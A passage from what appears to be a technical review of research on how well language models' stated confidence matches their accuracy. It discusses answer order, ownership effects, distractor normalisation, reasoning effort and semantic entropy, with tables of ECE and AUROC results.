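If committing to an answer strongly caused overconfidence, the late confidence numbers should have been worse than the early ones. But the second prompt asked for careful work, and working out a solution could have improved the late numbers by more than committing to an answer harmed them. The paper also reports no average confidence for either stage, so the test used on the CALIBER figures can't be applied here.

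Some of what a model seems to learn about its reliability by answering can already be predicted from how it processes the question, even though the confidence percentage it gives before answering doesn't reflect it. In the open models, the study trained linear probes to predict correctness from activations before and after the answer. It then trained another predictor to imitate the late probe using only the early activations. On factual questions, the ordinary early probe had an AUROC of 0.696, the imitator 0.731 and the late probe 0.756.

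### Asking for confidence without any answer

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about order. Its method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, borrows from psychology experiments in which people estimate their score on a quiz. It first asks the model how many of ten questions it can answer correctly. A separate prompt then asks for answers to the same questions, as option letters only. The model therefore has none of its own answers in context when it estimates its score.

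In the obvious baseline, the model answers each question and states its confidence, but that confidence then applies to a single answer instead of a batch. In a fairer baseline from the same study, the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The researchers tested all three methods on physics, chemistry and biology questions from GPQA and from MMLU's high-school and college sets. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the nine sets.

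| Model | Confidence with each answer | Ten answers, then a count | A count without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the nine individual results. The paper's own column of averages swaps the rows for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the 58.4% reduction listed for GPT-4o is Claude 3 Sonnet's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

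Removing the answers lowered calibration error (ECE) in all three models, even against the fairer baseline. The reductions were largest on hard questions. In GPQA chemistry, where GPT-4o got under 40% right, its ECE was 30.6 when it counted after answering and 16.1 when it counted without answering. On easy questions, the method often raised the error. Llama 3 answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly, but its ECE rose from 5.0 to 17.1 because its confidence was now too low.

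The large gains on hard sets and losses on easy ones are what we would expect if leaving out the answers mostly lowers stated confidence for all questions. The researchers describe Llama's and Claude's confidence as fairly flat across levels of difficulty, and only GPT-4o's followed accuracy more closely under the new method. They don't report AUROC.

A smaller test with GPT-4o on 100 SimpleQA questions shows the shift most clearly. Accuracy was 36% in both conditions, but the model's average confidence fell 53 points, from 78% after answering to 25% without answering. The reported ECE of 6 for the second condition can't be right, since ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.

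The disagreement with *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* is smaller than it looks, because the models in that study had worked through each problem by the time they stated their confidence after the answer. In the quiz study, accuracy was about the same whether the prompt asked for bare letters or for answers plus a count, so the models probably did little extra working in either case. Confidence stated after the answer would then be based on almost nothing except the fact that the model had chosen one. It seems likely that committing to an answer raises confidence, and that worked reasoning supplies evidence that can outweigh this effect. The models' age could also matter, since the quiz study used models from 2024.

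Confidence estimates given without an answer have their own biases. The models' estimates rose when Xu and colleagues told them to act as experts and fell when they were told to act as laymen. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

If committing to an answer raises confidence, the cause could be that the answer is visible, that it is the model's own, or both. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* varied only whether Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice and a chance to change its answer. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". When the advice was blank and the first choice visible, it never changed. Some of the difference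 is chance, because a model that samples afresh at temperature 1 will sometimes pick the other option. The study measured confidence from token probabilities, so it supports a general preference for one's own earlier choice more than an effect on stated percentages.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested ownership more directly. Chat models read a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers put the same answer to an MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

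| How the model reported confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| One of seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The effect on percentages varied from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B, and was 11.2 points in GPT-5.2, a commercial model. It also appeared on other kinds of question, averaging 10.1 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Sycophancy, the common tendency of models to defer to users, would have produced the opposite result.

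Because the answer came before the rating in both conditions, order alone can't explain the gap. The conditions differed in whose answer it appeared to be, but also in their opening instructions and in whether the question referred to "your answer" or "the answer". The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole change in framing, not just the turn label.

A model can have good reason to be more confident in an answer because it chose it. If it gets 70% of such questions right, it should put about 70% on its answer. But the researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, so at least three were options it would not normally have picked. The gap might be quite different for answers a model actually gave. And since three in four of the rated answers were wrong by design, anything that lowered the stated confidence would have improved ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues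 recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This is easy to do and would probably reduce overconfidence in many models, but they don't show that it helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning may not remove the effect of a committed answer on stated confidence. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness, and the median AUROC gap was about as large in reasoning models (0.16) as in the others (0.13). All of these models rated their confidence after answering, so the result doesn't show that answering caused the gap. In Gemma 3 27B, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found only a weak trace of the upcoming rating just before the answer and a strong one just after it.

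### Suggestibility and incompatible claims

Moving an answer into the user's turn lowered the model's confidence but did not make it consistent. Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to about 100%. Depending on how the model reported confidence, the average total ran from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as its own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Something besides whose answer it appears to be must also be raising confidence.

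Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models are suggestible. When a model knows little about a topic, it is more willing to accept a claim simply because the claim appears in its context. They imagine a model that is 90% confident that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. The confidences add up to 180%, although at most one of the claims can be true. They point out that this isn't strictly irrational, because the model sees a different claim in each conversation and might reasonably treat it as a hint.

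A fixed habit of writing high numbers would also produce totals above 100%, but if suggestibility is the cause, the totals should be higher on questions the model can't answer. The researchers tested this on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with Qwen3-8B, which generated ten candidate answers to each question and then judged each candidate separately. The total confidence was often near zero on questions the model got wrong, which suggests it has some ability to detect when it can't answer. But the totals on other questions it got wrong were very large, and both the mean and the median were higher than on questions it got right. This is decent evidence that uncertainty makes models accept more claims, though the test measured confidence with P(True), not with percentages the model wrote.

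Their correction, called DINCO, uses these inconsistent judgements to scale confidence down. The model generates several rival claims, known as distractors, and rates each one in a separate prompt. Let f(c₀) be its confidence in its own answer and f(c) its confidence in a distractor c. Then

total = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c))

normalised confidence = f(c₀) ÷ total

The weight u(c) reduces how much a distractor counts if it repeats another one, and k(c) does the same if the distractor doesn't contradict the answer. A small separate language model supplies both weights.

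In the birth-year example, the model answers 1980 and rates it at 0.9, and it also rates 1990 at 0.9. The total is 1.8, so the normalised confidence is 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5. If the list contained the 1990 claim twice in different words, each copy would get a weight of about ½ and the total would stay at 1.8. A claim that he was born in Seoul would get a weight near 0 because it is compatible with 1980.

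DINCO then averages the result with self-consistency. If three of five sampled answers were 1980, the final figure would be (0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.55. A model that had learned the date might give 0.95 to 1980 and 0.03 to 1990. The total, 0.98, would be below 1, so the formula would set it to 1 and the normalised confidence would stay at 0.95.

This works only if the model rates each claim separately. When a single prompt asks for several guesses with probabilities, the model can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up, which hides the inconsistency.

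Normalising can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because it cuts confidence most on questions where the model accepts many rival answers. On TriviaQA, normalisation alone lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. It also improved both measures for three other small models. The full DINCO method, which adds averaging with self-consistency, reached an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879 for Qwen3-8B. DINCO used ten calls to the model and outperformed self-consistency with 100 samples.

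Most of these results again use P(True). When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had GPT-4.1 write percentages instead for SimpleQA questions, the full method had a low ECE (0.161), but its AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for self-consistency. The correction also assumes that one of the listed claims is true. If Kang was born in neither year, 50% is still far too high. Adding more distractors reduces this problem, as long as the model assigns them enough confidence to raise the total.

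### Crossing order with reasoning

Ownership has the best direct support among the proposed causes, at least for models that rate an answer without a chain of thought. Suggestibility is plausible and explains why models are also overconfident in other people's answers, but there is less evidence that it affects written percentages. There is little evidence that order alone causes overconfidence. Most studies in which models worked out their answers found that confidence stated after the answer was better, and the strongest result against answering first comes from a study in which models did little or no working. Much of the remaining overconfidence may come from a learned habit of stating high numbers, including the weak dependence on the answer that Seo and colleagues found.

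None of these experiments tested R1-32B, and one combination is missing from all of them.

| | Number before the answer | Number after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Xu and colleagues, count without answers | Podolak and Verma, zero budget |
| Reasoning first | Missing | Podolak and Verma, longer budgets; *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* |

To test this, researchers could save one chain of thought per question at each of two reasoning budgets, say zero and 500 tokens. From each saved chain, the model would state its confidence before the answer in one run and after the same answer in another. Both runs use the same reasoning, so only the order differs. A third run could attribute the answer to the user, with the wording otherwise unchanged, to separate the effect of order from the effect of the answer being the model's own.

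Long reasoning chains often name the answer well before they end. In those cases, a confidence score placed between the chain and the formal answer would still come after the model had effectively committed. Researchers would need to analyse these chains separately or cut them off before the model settles on a candidate.

The main outcome would be average confidence minus accuracy, which should be zero in every condition if the model is well calibrated. The 270 questions that Podolak and Verma used would probably be enough. If the change in confidence between two orders had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, its average would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. If commitment causes the overconfidence, stated confidence should be lower before the answer than after it at both budgets. If missing reasoning causes it, the order should make little difference and the longer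 budget should reduce overconfidence in both orders. A large effect of order at zero tokens that shrinks at 500 would mean that reasoning offsets the effect of committing to an answer, which is the best guess from the studies so far.

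## Whether longer reasoning makes verbalised confidence more reliable

Two studies that first appeared in mid-2025 seem to disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models of the same size, and that calibration improves as the chain of thought unfolds. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. Much of the conflict comes from what they compared. Yoon and colleagues compared long, exploratory chains with short ones or none, while Mei and colleagues gave larger reasoning budgets to models that were already reasoning.

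### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues paired six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. Every model had to reason before answering, but the non-reasoning models mostly reasoned directly towards an answer, while the reasoning models tried alternatives and backtracked.

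The researchers report that the reasoning model did better on all their calibration measures in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their detailed results support only 32, because R1-32B had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-32B on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). Two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, also have identical figures on all six sets, which is probably a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

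Factual questions again give the cleanest comparison. On TriviaQA, R1-32B got 72.7% right and Qwen2.5-32B got 71.8%, but R1-32B was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042 against 0.129. Qwen2.5-32B gave one of the top two confidence levels more than 80% of the time. R1-32B used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%. Its lead in AUROC was small (0.782 against 0.769) and could be due to chance, because each model's AUROC varied by about 0.02 across resamples of the questions.

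The gain in calibration also depends on how the model states its confidence. The researchers' main prompt used ten confidence levels, each with a description. They also tried the descriptions alone and a bare number such as 0.95.

| Questions | Form of the confidence | ECE, R1-32B | ECE, Qwen2.5 | AUROC, R1-32B | AUROC, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ten levels | 0.042 | 0.129 | 0.782 | 0.769 |
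| | Description only | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| | Bare number | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.806 | 0.735 |
| NonambigQA | Ten levels | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| | Description only | 0.219 | 0.259 | 0.736 | 0.705 |
| | Bare number | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.770 | 0.672 |

When R1-32B stated its confidence as a plain number, it lost nearly all of its lead in calibration (ECE), but its lead in discrimination (AUROC) grew. Podolak and Verma found the same pattern with percentages. Reasoning therefore seems to help discrimination more than calibration when a model states a plain number.

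### Confidence along the chain

Yoon and colleagues interrupted reasoning chains after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence. On TriviaQA, each further tenth lowered R1-32B's ECE by about 0.007 and raised its AUROC by about 0.008, while accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Another reasoning model, GLM-Z1, improved two to three times as fast. The non-reasoning models, interrupted in the same way, did not improve steadily, so the trend isn't just an effect of cutting chains short.

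This test only covers reasoning up to the point where the model stopped on its own. When the researchers appended "Wait" to finished chains to prolong them, calibration didn't reliably improve, and they suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. Podolak and Verma did see slow gains up to thousands of tokens, but on their mathematical questions the extra tokens also let R1-32B finish its calculations.

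The researchers then removed parts of R1-32B's reasoning chains and asked the model again for its confidence. They first cut the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 edit the shortened chains, either deleting hedges such as "I think" or removing everything that didn't directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking.

| What R1-32B could read | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
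|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Also no hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Also no alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. This holds for ECE, which rose sharply when they pruned the chains, but is much less clear for AUROC. The pruned chains also lacked the confidence assessment, so the second row is the fair baseline. Against it, AUROC fell by 0.029 on TriviaQA and rose by 0.010 on NonambigQA, differences small enough that they could be noise. On NonambigQA, AUROC was still much higher with the pruned chains (0.728) than with no chain (0.618).

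Removing the rival answers did not ruin R1-32B's ranking, which it should have done if the model needed to see them to judge its own answer. This complicates the self-sampling view. The model can apparently judge a good deal from the supporting facts alone, perhaps because a model that knows little about a topic can only write vague support. The alternatives mainly keep its stated confidence from going too high, as we would expect if the model weighs whatever evidence is in its context.

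Deleting the hedges made calibration worse but discrimination better. R1-32B then stated either 95% or 65% on almost every TriviaQA question. These values were too high on average but separated right from wrong answers well. Some of the improvement in discrimination may come from GPT-4.1's edits, which could have made true claims more assertive than false ones. The study doesn't test this.

A last experiment gave non-reasoning models three examples of R1-32B's thinking to imitate. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5 and a third model, EXAONE-3.5, also improved on every measure. This is good evidence that the style of reasoning matters, not only the training behind it. The gains are somewhat inflated, though, because the baseline was a two-turn prompt that had mostly done worse than the ordinary one. Against the ordinary prompt,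 Qwen2.5's AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.784. The experiment also lacked a control with three examples of direct reasoning, so some of the improvement might come from having worked examples of any kind.

### Harder factual questions

R1-32B looks much worse in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), although the study compares it with the same Qwen2.5 model. The researchers asked for confidence as a percentage after the reasoning and used harder factual questions. They also compared full R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company.

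| Questions | Measure | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Full R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 23.0% | 68.0% |
| | ECE | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.942 |
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
| | AUROC | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA and FreshQA | Questions not attempted | 2,492 | 76 | 480 | 81 |

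R1-32B had a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5 on the AIME problems because it answered far more of them correctly, even though its average confidence was slightly higher. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. That sum is about 85% for Qwen2.5 and 90% for R1-32B.

On SimpleQA, where both of the smaller models got fewer than 8% right, R1-32B's ECE was higher than Qwen2.5's. R1-32B also rarely said "I don't know", declining only 76 questions across SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual set, compared with 2,492 for Qwen2.5. Of the extra questions R1-32B attempted, it got only 3.7% right, with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of around 75%.

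Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only on questions that a model attempted, which favoured Qwen2.5 because it declined the ones that were hardest for it. But R1-32B was also more overconfident on the questions that both models attempted. Their accuracy on those questions was nearly the same (17.5% and 17.4%), while ECE was 0.640 for R1-32B and 0.591 for Qwen2.5.

The researchers suggest that reasoning training leaves small models less aware of the limits of their knowledge. Another explanation is that R1-32B never learned to decline. Its developers started from the base version of Qwen2.5, which lacked the general training given to the version in the comparison. Full R1 also declined less often than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate and much better calibrated, so declining less did little harm.

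These results are consistent with the TriviaQA result, because TriviaQA is much easier and Yoon and colleagues forced R1-32B to assess its confidence before choosing a described level. When R1-32B gave just a number instead, its calibration on factual questions was already no better than Qwen2.5's.

### Raising the effort setting

Mei and colleagues tested full R1, o3-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All four tended to be overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the worst. The overconfidence was hard to see on the easier sets, MMLU and the science questions in ARC-Challenge, because accuracy there was above 90%. It was obvious on SimpleQA, where no model reached 40% accuracy.

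Only o3-mini and Claude took part in the experiment on effort, because the other two offered too little control over the length of their reasoning. The researchers used low, medium and high settings and averaged the two models' results. From low to high effort:

- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5 points.
- On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, neither changed much.
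- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by much more.

Averaged over all five question sets, calibration improved with reasoning effort, although the paper's abstract says that deeper reasoning makes models even more overconfident.

The GPQA result shows why both statements can be true. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points (10.8 − 5.5), which is less than accuracy rose, so ECE fell. On SimpleQA, confidence rose more than accuracy, and ECE went up. More effort therefore seems to raise stated confidence on hard questions, and calibration improves only if accuracy rises by more. Reasoning can greatly improve answers to graduate-level science questions, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

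On TriviaQA, by contrast, R1-32B was less confident than Qwen2.5 at nearly equal accuracy, averaging about 77% against about 85% by the same arithmetic. A chain that raises real alternatives can lower confidence compared with a short, direct one. Once a model already reasons this way, extra effort may mostly add arguments for the answer it has chosen. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results and the failure of "Wait" to help.

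Zeng and colleagues found that when models chose their own reasoning length on science questions, longer chains had lower accuracy and lower confidence, most clearly in full R1. ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens. Since harder questions lead to longer chains, these results don't show what would happen if a model spent longer on the same question.

### Wrong answers at low and high effort

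Comparing average confidence on wrong answers at two effort levels can mislead, because the model gets a different set of questions wrong at each level. Suppose a model gets 50 questions wrong at low effort. Twenty are slips, on which it states 70% confidence, and thirty are misconceptions, on which it states 90%. Its average confidence on wrong answers is 82%. At high effort it corrects all the slips and changes nothing else. The average is now 90%, although the model hasn't become more confident in any answer. Correcting errors can also lower the average, if the remaining errors are on harder questions for which the model states lower confidence.

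Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Since every answer was wrong, ECE equals average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 points in o3-mini and 2 points in Claude. Selection between effort levels can't explain that rise, because the questions stayed the same.

However, a model can become more confident in its persistent errors without becoming worse calibrated. For example, a model that can't distinguish 100 questions by difficulty might get 50 right at low effort and state 50% confidence on each, then get 60 right at high effort and state 60%. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its confidence in the 40 answers that stayed wrong has risen by 10 percentage points. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm because it includes the right answers as well.

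Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave MMLU questions to seven non-reasoning models, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the models' confidence, and more so on wrong answers than on right ones. Over all questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five models and fell in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. To hold the answer constant, they also compared only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times. On these, ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

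This study measured the probability of the chosen option's token and didn't ask the models to state their confidence. After a chain that ends by favouring option b, the token "b" is almost certain to come next, however weak the argument was, so the probability reflects how clearly the chain points to an answer. Confidence also had less room to rise on right answers, which started closer to 100%. The result is a good reason not to use token probabilities after reasoning, but it is weak evidence about verbalised confidence.

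### Asking for a second look

If reasoning models talk themselves into their answers, a fresh reader might be more critical. Mei and colleagues tested this with a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. First, the model answers a question and states its confidence. Then a new session of the same model receives the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and states how likely the answer is to be correct. It can't change the answer. The researchers tried three versions of the second prompt:

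- The neutral version asks the model to think about the reasoning and give a confidence.
- The critical version asks it to identify flaws in the reasoning.
- The strictest version also asks for flaws but hides the confidence from the first session.

On one GPQA question about chemical rearrangements, o3-mini chose the wrong option with 95% confidence. Its confidence was still 95% under the neutral prompt, 75% under the critical one and 80% under the strictest. Claude chose a different wrong option with 90% confidence, and its confidence rose to 95% under all three prompts.

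The averages were similar. The neutral prompt raised ECE slightly, while the other two lowered it in most cases. Full R1 and o3-mini improved, mostly on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. The researchers couldn't explain this but suggest that something in Claude's undisclosed design may be the cause.

A prompt that asks for flaws tends to lower confidence whether or not there are any. On SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong, lower confidence automatically improves ECE. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether reviewing the reasoning helped the models find their errors. The prompt also describes the reasoning as another model's work, which could lower confidence by itself, given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found about models' confidence in their own answers.

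Having a model reassess its answer without asking it to look for flaws can worsen calibration. Zeng and colleagues had models answer in one turn and evaluate their own confidence in the next. Full R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, whereas the critical prompts had the opposite effect. So the instruction to look for mistakes, or the fresh session, probably matters more than the extra reasoning.

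### Tests on models of 2026

Work on newer models supports the view that some reasoning helps but further effort adds little. The most direct test is *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-5 at three effort settings on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were puzzles or calculations, and others were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

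| GPT-5 effort | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |

The researchers say that effort "broadly tracks calibration", but all of the improvement came between low and standard effort. Even that improvement is uncertain, because the Brier score at low effort varied by about 0.016 between runs. Accuracy and ECE hardly changed, so any real gain was probably in discrimination.

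Differences between models were much larger than differences between settings. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Overconfidence is therefore no longer universal among leading models, at least on this test, but it hasn't disappeared. Choi, George and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at three effort levels each in *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, and report an average stated confidence above 0.91 on wrong answers.

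Working through a problem can also improve one model's calibration and worsen another's. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) found that on logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE was lower after solving than before (0.286 against 0.483), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was higher (0.472 against 0.341). The AUROCs match those in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, so the two papers probably report the same data and are not separate evidence.

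Two other studies asked models for a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, instead of a confidence in a single answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates, but not enough to produce a significant improvement.

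Their results also show a selection effect. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens before giving a valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, and its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%. The median rose because the model had started answering the harder questions, so the increase doesn't show that more reasoning made it less accurate.

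*QuantSightBench* (2026) found that higher effort generally improved the calibration of forecast ranges, although GPT-5.1 gained very little. This result may be more favourable than that of Hobor and colleagues because the forecasting prompts supplied background information, while Hobor and colleagues relied on what the models remembered. That would match the earlier contrast between GPQA, where effort improved calibration, and SimpleQA, where it made calibration worse.

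## Whether semantic entropy and verbalised confidence measure the same thing

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary, while verbalised confidence is the model's claim about how likely one particular answer is to be right. Studies often treat the two as interchangeable estimates of a model's uncertainty, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) point out in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. In the invented museum example, where seven of ten sampled answers were Cambridge and one was London, the entropy is the same whichever of the two the model finally answers, but the model's stated confidence should be far higher for Cambridge.

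Self-consistency has something in common with both. It comes from sampling, as entropy does, but it describes a single answer.

### Four combinations of entropy and confidence

Either score can be high or low whatever the other one is, and every combination can be reasonable.

| Semantic entropy | Stated confidence | Question | Why both values can be reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | What is the active ingredient in Tylenol? | The model knows the only correct answer |
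| Low | Low | Who is the mayor of Cambridge? | The model has learned one name, but the office changes hands every year |
| High | High | Which over-the-counter drug can I take for a headache? | Several answers are correct and the model knows them |
| High | Low | In what year did De Morgan publish "Trochoidal Curve"? | The model is guessing and admits it |

In the mayor's case, stated confidence could reflect the chance that the name is out of date, which sampling can't detect because the model may still give the same name each time.

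Wrong answers can also produce the same combinations of scores. A model that always gives Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace, with 95% confidence, gets the same scores as one that correctly names the drug in Tylenol. A model that gives a different year for De Morgan's article each time, always with 95% confidence, scores like one that correctly names a different headache drug each time.

The frequency of mixed cases is hard to estimate because it depends on the cutoff between high and low. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples in small Qwen2.5 models, after rescaling the stated confidence to match accuracy. With a cutoff of 50%, 86 of 842 questions combined low confidence with high agreement, and only 9 combined high confidence with low agreement. Almost no questions could count as high confidence, because the rescaled values never exceeded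 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and test set.

### Errors that a model repeats

If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if the model knew the answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied persistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 81 of 200 TriviaQA questions wrongly. When the user asked it to answer again, it got all 81 wrong again and repeated its first answer on 67. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none of them.

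Tran's setup partly determined these results. In the follow-up message, Tran told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure the answer was wrong. Tran also made the model choose the most likely token at every step, so the same question in a fresh chat should produce the same answer. Samples at a higher temperature might have varied more, and Tran didn't measure semantic entropy.

The model did better when Tran let it decline to answer. It declined on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct, which is far too often. As a yes-or-no confidence signal, declining has an AUROC of 0.66. It still carried some information that the model's repeated answers did not.

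Another way to look for repeated errors is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, calls this same-model self-verification and measures P(True) for the option a model chose in multiple-choice questions. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's self-check had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.753 for a score based on the total probability of each option's text. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the kind of error a model is likely to repeat, the self-check's AUROC fell to 0.667, below the probability score's 0.742.

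In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model ranked its answers no better than chance on either set, with AUROCs of 0.463 and 0.494. However, it got only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, about the same as guessing. Phalod scored the options directly, without letting the model reason, so these results provide little evidence of how well a reasoning model can check an answer it has worked out.

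### Questions with several correct answers

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show how sampling measures give misleading results on questions with several correct answers. In their illustration, a model answers one question about Tylenol and one about headaches 20 times each, and 18 of the answers to each question are correct. All 18 correct answers to the Tylenol question name acetaminophen, while 6 of those to the headache question name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. If the two wrong answers to each question agree with each other, the entropy is 0.33 nats for the Tylenol question and 0.90 for the headache question, although the model is equally accurate on both.

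To measure the effect, the researchers built a set of 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. Many follow templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", where a wider range of years allows more correct answers. They tested 15 confidence measures on nine models, none of them a reasoning model. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six. All confidence scores range from 0 to 100.

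| Measure | Confidence, one correct answer | Confidence, six correct answers | AUROC, one-answer questions only | AUROC, all questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, converted to confidence | 60.8 | 45.2 | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Self-consistency | 51.3 | 35.9 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8 | 92.3 | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Confidence stated in a second turn | 63.6 | 54.4 | 0.665 | 0.639 |
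| P(True) | 79.2 | 75.4 | 0.729 | 0.667 |

Entropy-based confidence fell by about 16 points while accuracy rose by about 14. This also worsened discrimination on the mixed set, because the questions that the model was most likely to answer correctly now looked the most uncertain. The effect was stronger in larger models, probably because they can produce more of the correct answers. Self-consistency fell by 15.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 5.6 in the 8-billion one.

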